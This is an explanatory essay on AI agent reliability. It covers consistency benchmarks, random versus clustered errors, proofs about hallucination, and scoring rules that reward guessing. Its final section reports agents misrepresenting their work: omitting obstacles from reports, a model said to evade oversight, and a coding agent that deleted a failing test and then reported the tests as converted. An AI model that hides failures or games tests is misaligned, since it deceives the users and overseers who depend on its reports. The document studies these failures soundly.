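Commercial aviation is the strongest historical counterexample to the pessimistic version of the view that failures move elsewhere in the system. Computers now do most of the routine flying under pilots' supervision, and flying is far safer than it was in the 1970s. Better engines, navigation and training contributed along with automation, but keeping people as supervisors clearly didn't prevent the improvement.

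Bainbridge's concerns still apply in the cockpit, and airlines spend heavily to address them by sending pilots back to simulators throughout their careers. Even in 1983, she thought automation sometimes helped. She cited research in which an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, a complex setting, although people controlled a single simple process better by hand.

Most firms that use AI agents lack aviation's advantages. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and its design then changes slowly, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months. A crash is also obvious, and investigators can usually find its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms have caused. A wrong payment falls between the two, because an accountant could trace it but may never notice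 it. Firms can copy aviation's training and investigations, but they have less reason to pay for them when their failures are small and hidden.

### What would count against the relocation view

A prediction that failures will either persist or move could fit almost any outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their broader thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers. They also think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it.

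Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a 2025 joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, and several forecasters from the AI Futures Project. Both sides agree that this view will have failed if, within a decade, companies build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people. But agents could become dependable at ordinary office work long before AI meets that standard.

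In the statement, the forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident. The forecasters think such flaws will probably disappear within ten years and could do so within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. Evidence that AI booked flights as dependably as travel agents by the early 2030s would count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Continued failures in 2029 would do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides already consider them possible.

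A better test of relocation would follow one kind of work, such as a firm's refunds, through several new models. Researchers would record the model's errors, how many went undetected, what those cost, and how much time people spent on checking and repairs. The relocation view would be wrong about this work if undetected errors per refund fell as fast as the model's own errors, without extra spending on checks elsewhere. In the earlier example, undetected errors would have to fall from 1% to 0.1%.

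The firm could also leave a random sample of low-risk refunds unreviewed and compare the losses with those on reviewed refunds. If the losses were the same, the model might no longer need reviewers, or the reviewers might have stopped catching anything. To find out which, the firm would have to audit both groups thoroughly and count the remaining errors.

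## Do models become more consistent as they become more accurate?

A firm could review fewer refunds if its agent treated each kind of refund the same way every time, because any kind that passed a thorough audit would keep passing. Average scores don't show whether newer models have become this consistent. Researchers at Princeton, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have tested this by running models repeatedly on the same tasks. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because a model can be consistent by always succeeding or by always failing.

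### How Princeton tested 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-6 Astra. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web and reading a spreadsheet, and each has one short correct answer. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, which has 50 tasks. The researchers excluded 24 of them for faults such as wrong answer keys and used the other 26.

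The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions, then changed the conditions and tested the agents again. In some runs, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In others, tools failed or returned data in a new format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check.

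The overall reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency measures whether the agent had similar outcomes, took similar actions and used similar resources each time. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent states 90% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

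An error in the first version of Rabanser and colleagues' study made agents look less consistent than they were. The formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored no better than one that succeeded in three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. The first version reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. With the correction and newer models added, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87 for the two benchmarks combined.

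### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The table compares two OpenAI models released about four months apart, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, to show which parts of reliability changed. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the τ-bench figures come from its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The version of GPT-5.2 shown ran without extended reasoning.

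| | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

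GPT-5.5 was almost twice as accurate on GAIA, but its outcome consistency hardly changed. Princeton describes it as no more reliable on that benchmark than its predecessors. Its overall score in the table is higher than GPT-5.2's, but more than half of the difference arises because GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its accuracy when tools failed. Princeton may have been comparing GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, which the study also tested.

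Across all 15 agents in Princeton's table, the more accurate ones nearly always had higher overall reliability, with a correlation of about 0.92. The least accurate agent got 16.7% of tasks right and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate got 80.0% right and scored 0.85. A chart of both measures makes reliability look flatter than it should, because even the least accurate agent scores so high on reliability that there is little room to rise. Between those two agents, the gap to perfect accuracy shrank by about three-quarters and the gap to perfect reliability by about half, so reliability still lags, but by less than it appears on the chart.

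The way Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability automatically produces some of this correlation. If an agent always reports 90% confidence, its predictability score rises from 0.32 to 0.83 as its accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80%, even though it has become no better at recognizing its errors. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the overall score. Outcome consistency alone has a correlation of only about 0.43 with accuracy.

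Most agents were almost perfectly robust to tool faults, and eight of the 15 lost no accuracy. But the test was fairly mild. The test software introduced a fault into a fifth of tool calls, then tried up to three times to recover from it. According to the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, all three attempts failed only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent itself would have met an error on about 2% of its calls. The scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a longer failure, such as an hour-long database outage.

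Rewording caused more errors, especially on GAIA. The agent with the highest overall reliability on that benchmark answered 68.5% of the original questions correctly but only about 53% of the reworded ones. On τ-bench, rewording had little effect on most leading models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, a misreading may lead to a different web search, and every later step then builds on the wrong results.

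Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of resources was also unpredictable. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA means that its use of resources typically varied by about half the average between runs of the same question.

Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while an agent that got only a quarter of the questions right scored 0.76. Recent models break fewer rules, and GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench conversations. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o judged whether rules were broken, so these results include any mistakes it made.

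### Consistent success and consistent failure

Because consistent failure also scores 1, outcome consistency is a poor guide to whether an agent's successes will last. Combining it with accuracy gives a more useful figure. For a task with success rate p, the score of (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is p². Averaged over tasks, this is

accuracy − (1 − outcome consistency)/4

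The next table applies the formula to GAIA. Its last column is the chance that an agent that has succeeded at a task once will succeed when it runs the task again.

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Two runs both succeed | A success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate of the 15 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 9% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 33.2% | 0.58 | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 53% | 84% |
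| Most accurate of the 15 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 75% | 95% |

The most and least accurate agents have the same outcome consistency, 0.84, but the most accurate one repeats its successes far more dependably. The two GPT models also look equally consistent, but the newer one was more than twice as likely to succeed twice in a row. The figures are slightly too high because five runs give a rough estimate of each task's success rate, but that doesn't affect the comparison much.

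As agents have become more accurate, they have also become more likely to repeat a success, which is what a user wants to know after watching an agent complete a task. The Princeton finding about outcome consistency matters more to an operator who wants to identify an agent's weaknesses. About 40% of GPT-5.5's possible variation on GAIA came from differences between runs of the same question, so the operator couldn't just list the questions it gets wrong and send them to a person.

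Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. That may be true, but smaller models also fail more tasks on every attempt, which raises their consistency scores and weakens the finding. Rabanser and colleagues give the same explanation for agents that became more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

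### Whether enough accuracy makes consistency redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from capability. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, since it would always be consistent and could state complete confidence without ever being wrong. But they call the argument that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway "practically vacuous" for current models. They expect leading models to remain well short of perfect because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Meanwhile, two equally accurate models can fail in different ways, as systems A and B did.

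The objection applies well before accuracy reaches 100%. At accuracy a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. At 99% accuracy, even if every failure is random, two runs of the same task both succeed 98% of the time. This holds for a firm whose tasks stay the same, even if benchmarks get harder.

Their reply is stronger on robustness, because an agent that is 99% accurate on one set of instructions might do much worse when customers use their own words. It also holds for the agents in the study, none of which got more than 80% of tasks right overall. A firm that runs a task thousands of times will notice differences that look negligible over two runs.

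### Easy questions asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind has tested models on questions they nearly always get right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a report published on 24 November, describes a benchmark of 544 text and image prompts that most people can answer. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. Models answer each prompt directly, without tools, so a failure can't come from the software around an agent.

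The researchers tested 18 models, including small, fast ones. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one attempt, and each got at least one right answer in every family. But when a model had to answer every prompt in a family correctly on repeated attempts, the five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model with charted results scored 18.6%, even though it too nearly always got at least one right answer in a family.

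Four attempts at each of the four prompts make 16 answers per family. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is far higher, so the errors must be concentrated in particular prompts. A model that always failed 16 of the 544 prompts, each in a different family, and always answered the rest correctly would also be right about 97% of the time. It would pass 88% of families, which is much closer to the actual average.

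The inference depends on how many answers the family score covers. It must cover more than one answer to each prompt, because one of the top five models failed 19.5% of families. With only one answer per prompt, a model with a rounded score of 96% would be wrong on at most 4.5% of answers and so could fail at most 18% of families. Since the family score requires success across both repeated runs and related questions, the natural reading is that it covers four attempts at each prompt.

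Because their errors are bunched on certain prompts, the top models are more like system A, which always failed the same tasks, than system B, which could fail at any of them. An operator could in principle find the prompts a model fails by testing, but they would be hard to predict, because a model may pass one question in a family and fail another that looks equally easy to a person.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also varied the models' reasoning effort, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. A model that has misread the colours on a sign will probably reach the wrong answer however long it reasons. If a model were 97% accurate and visual questions caused 73% of its errors, fixing every other error would raise its accuracy only to about 97.8%. A firm whose agent reads scanned forms or photographs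 of damaged goods therefore has more reason to worry than one whose agent handles only typed messages.

The scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models got wrong. They started from failures people had shared on social media. In May and June 2026 they then wrote new prompts and kept one as the seed for a family only if at least one of five models gave a wrong answer in four attempts. The five included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Everyday questions chosen at random would almost certainly produce fewer failures.

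Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims "significant progress" by frontier models on the benchmark over six months but gives no figures. Scores would probably have risen a little even if the models had barely advanced, because the researchers kept prompts that particular models had failed. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, so the same models would probably do slightly better on a second try. Google also makes some of the models it tested. Still, the wide range of scores is good evidence that stronger models repeat their successes more dependably on short questions. Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so future scores may fall even if the models don't get worse.

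### Random errors and fixed ones

Anthropic researchers have measured what share of a model's errors is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They used a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that is the same on every run, and variance is the part that changes. They call the share due to variance incoherence:

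incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time, as system A does, and 1 if its errors are entirely random. On a task scored as right or wrong, system B averages 0.9 when it should score 1. Its squared bias is 0.1², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Variance therefore accounts for 0.09 of a total error of 0.10, which gives system B an incoherence of 0.9.

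A better model can have higher incoherence because incoherence measures the random share of total error. In the Princeton results for GAIA, the same calculation gives about 16% for GPT-5.2 and 27% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors overall, but only slightly fewer random ones. An operator would prefer it, although a larger share of its remaining errors would be hard to predict. Voting could remove those errors.

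Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and safety questions. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The clearest result was that errors became more random as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for every model and every kind of task.

Harder problems take longer, so difficulty could explain some of that pattern. But incoherence also rose sharply when a model spent longer than usual on the same problem, which differences between problems cannot explain. A run might take longer because it has already gone wrong, but an operator could still treat an unusually long run as a warning, much as MAKER discarded long responses in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly less random, so allowing more reasoning is not harmful in itself.

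Larger models' errors were less random on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size made no difference or made the errors more random. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a simple mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger models learned where to aim much faster than they learned to move there steadily, so bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (random error). Because these were toy models, the experiment can't establish what happens in commercial ones.

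Hägele and colleagues conclude that scaling alone won't eliminate incoherence, especially as people give better models longer tasks. Their data support a narrower conclusion about how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. Total error, bias and variance all fell with scale. A firm gains a great deal when its model's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, even if all the remaining errors are random.

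The random errors in this study and the clustered errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are probably both real. Kelly and colleagues asked short questions, and most failures came from misreading an image, which a model can do in the same way many times. Hägele and colleagues found the most randomness in long reasoning and long sequences of actions, where small early differences can make two runs diverge. A firm that uses AI to read forms should therefore expect errors it can locate by testing, while a firm that uses agents for long projects should expect more errors that a list of known weak spots would not predict.

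### Long conversations

In 2023 Microsoft released a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on a language model. Rabanser and colleagues describe how it became less stable in long conversations, defending invented facts and sometimes giving hostile replies. In one exchange it tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

Later models rarely fail so dramatically, but they can still perform poorly in long exchanges. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models did much worse when instructions were spread over several messages than when the same information came in one. Their best attempts were only a little worse, and most of the decline came from greater variation between attempts. The models often guessed at missing details early on, then built on those guesses even when later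 messages contradicted them.

Suppose a customer asks to change a flight, then adds that she is travelling with a child, then that she paid with a voucher. An agent that chose a flight after the first message may never properly reconsider it. A test that puts all three facts in the opening request would miss this failure. The models in that experiment are now old, and reasoning models may recover better, as they did in the running-total exercise by Sinha and colleagues. τ-bench includes conversations, but its 26 airline tasks are too few to show much about how results change with conversation length.

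### Benchmark size, temperature and scaffold

These studies have too few tasks to reliably detect small differences between models. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was 0.034 higher than GPT-5.2's. If one of the 26 tasks changed from three successes and two failures to five successes, the score would rise by 0.037, so a single task could account for the whole improvement. GAIA's 165 tasks give a margin of error of about ±0.06, which is small enough to distinguish 0.60 from 0.84 but not 0.58 from 0.60. With 136 families, the top models' scores in *Humanity's First Exam* have a margin of error of about six points either way.

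Five runs per task are also too few to distinguish a task that an agent fails one time in ten from one it fails one time in 1,000. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at a task passes all five runs 59% of the time, so agents may fail one time in ten on many tasks that look perfectly consistent in the Princeton data.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for models without reasoning, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They note that this may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to be accurate. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their normal settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so comparing them with older models run at temperature zero could hide some of their progress in consistency.

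The scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can change the results even more. When the Princeton researchers audited theirs, they found that every GAIA task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because a software component was missing. A fault like this lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, since the agent fails those tasks every time. The researchers also found that agents could reach the correct answers, either in a file on the same computer or on websites that had copied the benchmark. An agent that finds the answers only on some runs will look inconsistent for a reason unrelated to its ability. The researchers fixed these problems in the final version of the study.

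Time limits could add more variation. The agents had ten minutes for each GAIA task and five for each τ-bench task, so an agent that usually needed nine minutes for a GAIA task might fail because a website was slow. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and say that other scaffolds could produce quite different results. They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are closer to the agents that software firms use.

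## Is there a floor to error and can a model tell when it is wrong?

More accurate models repeat their successes more often, but that doesn't show how close to zero their error rates can get. Several researchers have tried to prove that language models will always produce some false statements. The most informative proof concerns a model that has only learned to imitate text, but a finished product can also say when it doesn't have an answer.

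### Why a model that imitates text makes things up

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers change how it behaves, for example by rewarding good answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that a base model that predicts text well should hallucinate even if all its training text is true.

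Birthdays show why. If the training text gives a person's birthday, the model can memorise it. If not, the model can only guess, because birthdays follow no pattern, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. The number of such guesses depends on how many people the text leaves out, which can be estimated with a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of statements appearing only once. Suppose a text contains ten statements about birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give a local politician's, and the other two give the birthdays of two people mentioned only once. Those last two statements are 20% of the total, so about 20% of further statements would be expected to concern somebody new. The model could memorise those two people's birthdays, but their share of the text indicates how much is missing.

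Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If there are N training examples and at least W possible wrong answers to each question, then with 99% probability the model's error rate is at least

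sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated, in a special sense explained below. For birthdays, W is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and a δ of zero, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so the floor is close to the best a calibrated model can achieve. The bound is much weaker with less data, falling to about 8% with a million examples.

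### Producing a true statement and recognising one

The birthday result is a special case of a broader argument that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. They use the model as a judge by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of possible true statements, then

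error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − V/E − δ

Both kinds of misjudgement lead to false output. When a false statement scores above the threshold, the model will produce it with at least the threshold probability. When true statements score below the threshold, a calibrated model must still give the low-scoring statements as a group the same total probability they have in the training text. False statements usually far outnumber true ones, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

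Calibration here concerns the probability of text, not whether stated confidence matches the success rate. It requires only that the statements above the threshold get the right total probability, and δ is how far their actual total is from that. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because scaling those probabilities down when the total is too high, or up when it is too low, improves the model's predictions.

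The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real text breaks both assumptions, which would probably raise the error rate. The 18% figure also assumes that the facts have no pattern, so it applies to birthdays and dissertation titles but not to the steps of a refund procedure, which follow rules. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on Kalai and Vempala's original framework, points out that the framework has no separate notion of truth. Under its definition of hallucination, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this difficulty by sorting statements into valid ones and errors.

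A new architecture would have the same error floor if it also learned to match the distribution of its training text, because the argument does not depend on predicting one token at a time.

Other floors have disappeared as models improved. Some language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model would make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so if the two openings were equally common, the model would be wrong at least half the time. Models that use the whole sentence don't have this problem.

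A more recent example is counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials, it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered one. Better reasoning can remove errors like this, but it cannot work out facts that nobody recorded, such as a person's birthday.

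### A proof about every possible question

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and that of a function, calculable by a computer, that gives the correct answer to every question. No language model can learn every such function, so the paper reaches the more sweeping conclusion that any model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate.

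Proofs like this rest on a diagonal argument. We list all the possible models, and separately list questions. We then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong.

The logic is sound, but the theorem gives almost no information about how often models fail in use. It holds equally for a model that is wrong once in a trillion questions and one that is wrong half the time, and users may never ask the question on which a given model fails. Its definition of hallucination is also stricter than most users would want, because it counts any reply that differs from the correct answer. If the correct answer is a date, "I don't know" is a hallucination.

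Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but deny that it explains the problems people have with real models. Cossio (2025) argues in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that the proof makes outside help, such as retrieval and human intervention, indispensable. But a model that searches a fixed collection of documents is also a computer program, so the same argument applies to it. The theorem isn't a reason to use retrieval or reviewers, though a firm may have good reasons to use them.

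### How grading teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that could give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and would reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be useless for most work. The bound doesn't apply to this program because it doesn't try to match the distribution of ordinary text, and post-training can move a language model in the same direction. Even a superhuman AI couldn't decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, but it could admit that it doesn't know the contents.

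Models still guess when they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations to the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

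Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty in advance. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. With a chance c of being right, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

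Suppose two models have the same knowledge. When they answer, they are right 95% of the time on 60 of 100 questions and 25% of the time on the other 40. One model is cautious and declines the 40 hard questions, while the other guesses.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 67 |
| Wrong | 3 | 33 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 57 | 67 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 34 |
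| Score with a penalty of 3 | 48 | −32 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 30 | −230 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank the guessing model first, although it makes 11 times as many errors.

The best penalty depends on the harm a wrong answer does, which varies too much between users for a public benchmark to capture, but a firm can work out its own. In the earlier invoice example, an undetected error cost $10 and a clerk's check cost 50 cents. If the clerk caught every error, the model should hand over any invoice on which its chance of error was above 5%, which means a threshold of 95% and a penalty of 19 points.

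The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring rules to measure the difference. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which chooses its own training rewards. Public benchmarks may encourage a developer to train models that guess, but they don't force it to.

### Whether a model can recognise its own errors

Abstention helps only if a model can identify the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it declines half of them at random, it will make about 50 errors in 500 answers. Errors per question fall from 10% to 5%, but errors per answer stay at 10%, so a user who receives an answer has no more reason to trust it. If the model's confidence is informative and 80 of the errors are among the questions it declines, errors fall to 2% of questions and 4% of answers.

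Base models contain some information about whether their answers are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is an old model, but its example shows that post-training can make a model's probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy. Agents in the Princeton study varied widely in how well their stated confidence separated successes from failures.

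An operator can sometimes detect a guess without asking the model how confident it is. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays were a sign that it was guessing, and software could ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as "I don't know". This would miss errors that recur on every run, as most of the errors in Google DeepMind's test of easy questions seem to.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

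OpenAI's 2025 results show how much the choice of measure matters. When the company released its reasoning model o3 that April, it reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures, compared with 16% for its older model o1. Many people took this as evidence that reasoning made models less truthful.

But o3 also gave more right answers, 59% compared with 47% for o1. If all the other responses were abstentions, o3 declined 8% of the questions and o1 declined 37%. The error rate among attempted answers would then be about 25% for o1 and 36% for o3, which is much less than a doubling. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. If wrong answers carry no penalty, o3 scores 12 points higher, but if each one loses a point, o1 scores higher, 31 to 26.

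AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in 2025, used another measure. It divided the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. By that measure, the guessing model in the table above has a hallucination rate of 100% because it never abstains, even though two-thirds of its answers are right. The cautious model's rate is 7%. Readers who take these rates to be the share of answers that are false would badly misjudge both models.

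OpenAI's headline results for its newest model don't separate mistakes from abstentions either. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the company's result for AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It failed at least once on the other 37.5%, and an operator would need to know whether it gave a wrong number or admitted that it couldn't find the right one.

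Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark in the same announcement, is stricter about fabrication. Work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But work must also meet every requirement to pass, so a draft that openly leaves out a required citation may also score zero. To discourage guessing, the benchmark would have to score a draft with an invented citation lower than a draft that admits the omission.

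Developers' own hallucination tests can be hard to relate to everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its October card for two other models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), measure hallucinations on cases that users had flagged. This is a sensible way to check whether a new model repeats known mistakes. But flagged cases are probably harder than average, so the error rate on them is likely to be higher than in ordinary use. They also leave out the mistakes that users never noticed, which do the most harm in unattended work.

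### What an agent leaves out of its report

An agent can also mislead its user by omission. For example, it might report that it has updated a customer database but leave out that 300 records wouldn't load. Every sentence in that report may be true, so a test that counts false statements would miss the problem.

OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which omit known obstacles from their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section called Blocker Deception that appears to cover this behaviour, and OpenAI's October card included a test with the same name. The November card's overview reports an increase without giving its size, so the rate could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 30%.

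GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September, had a similar fault. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. A model can therefore finish more of its work without reporting more accurately which parts it didn't finish.

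*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents. It comes from Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour and makes software for analysing agents' records. About 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. A firm with 1,000 such sessions a week could expect about 20 to contain such cases, although the rate will vary with the model and the work.

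In one case, a user asked the agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't get one of them to pass, so it deleted that test. The agent mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but its summary to the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. Better calibration would not have helped this user, because the agent had the information it needed to report the failure but didn't disclose it.

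Users rely on an agent's report to decide which jobs to check. As with errors that reviewers miss, a better agent can leave more failures hidden. If an agent leaves 10% of jobs unfinished but discloses 95% of these, the user is misled about 0.5% of all jobs. If its successor leaves only 5% unfinished but discloses 80% of these, the figure doubles to 1%.

Ordinary grading discourages an agent from disclosing an obstacle, much as it discourages a model from answering "I don't know". SWE-bench gives a point only if the repaired program passes its tests, so an agent that admits it couldn't fix the fault gets the same zero as one that falsely claims success. If people or other models also grade the written report, a confident summary may score higher than the admission.

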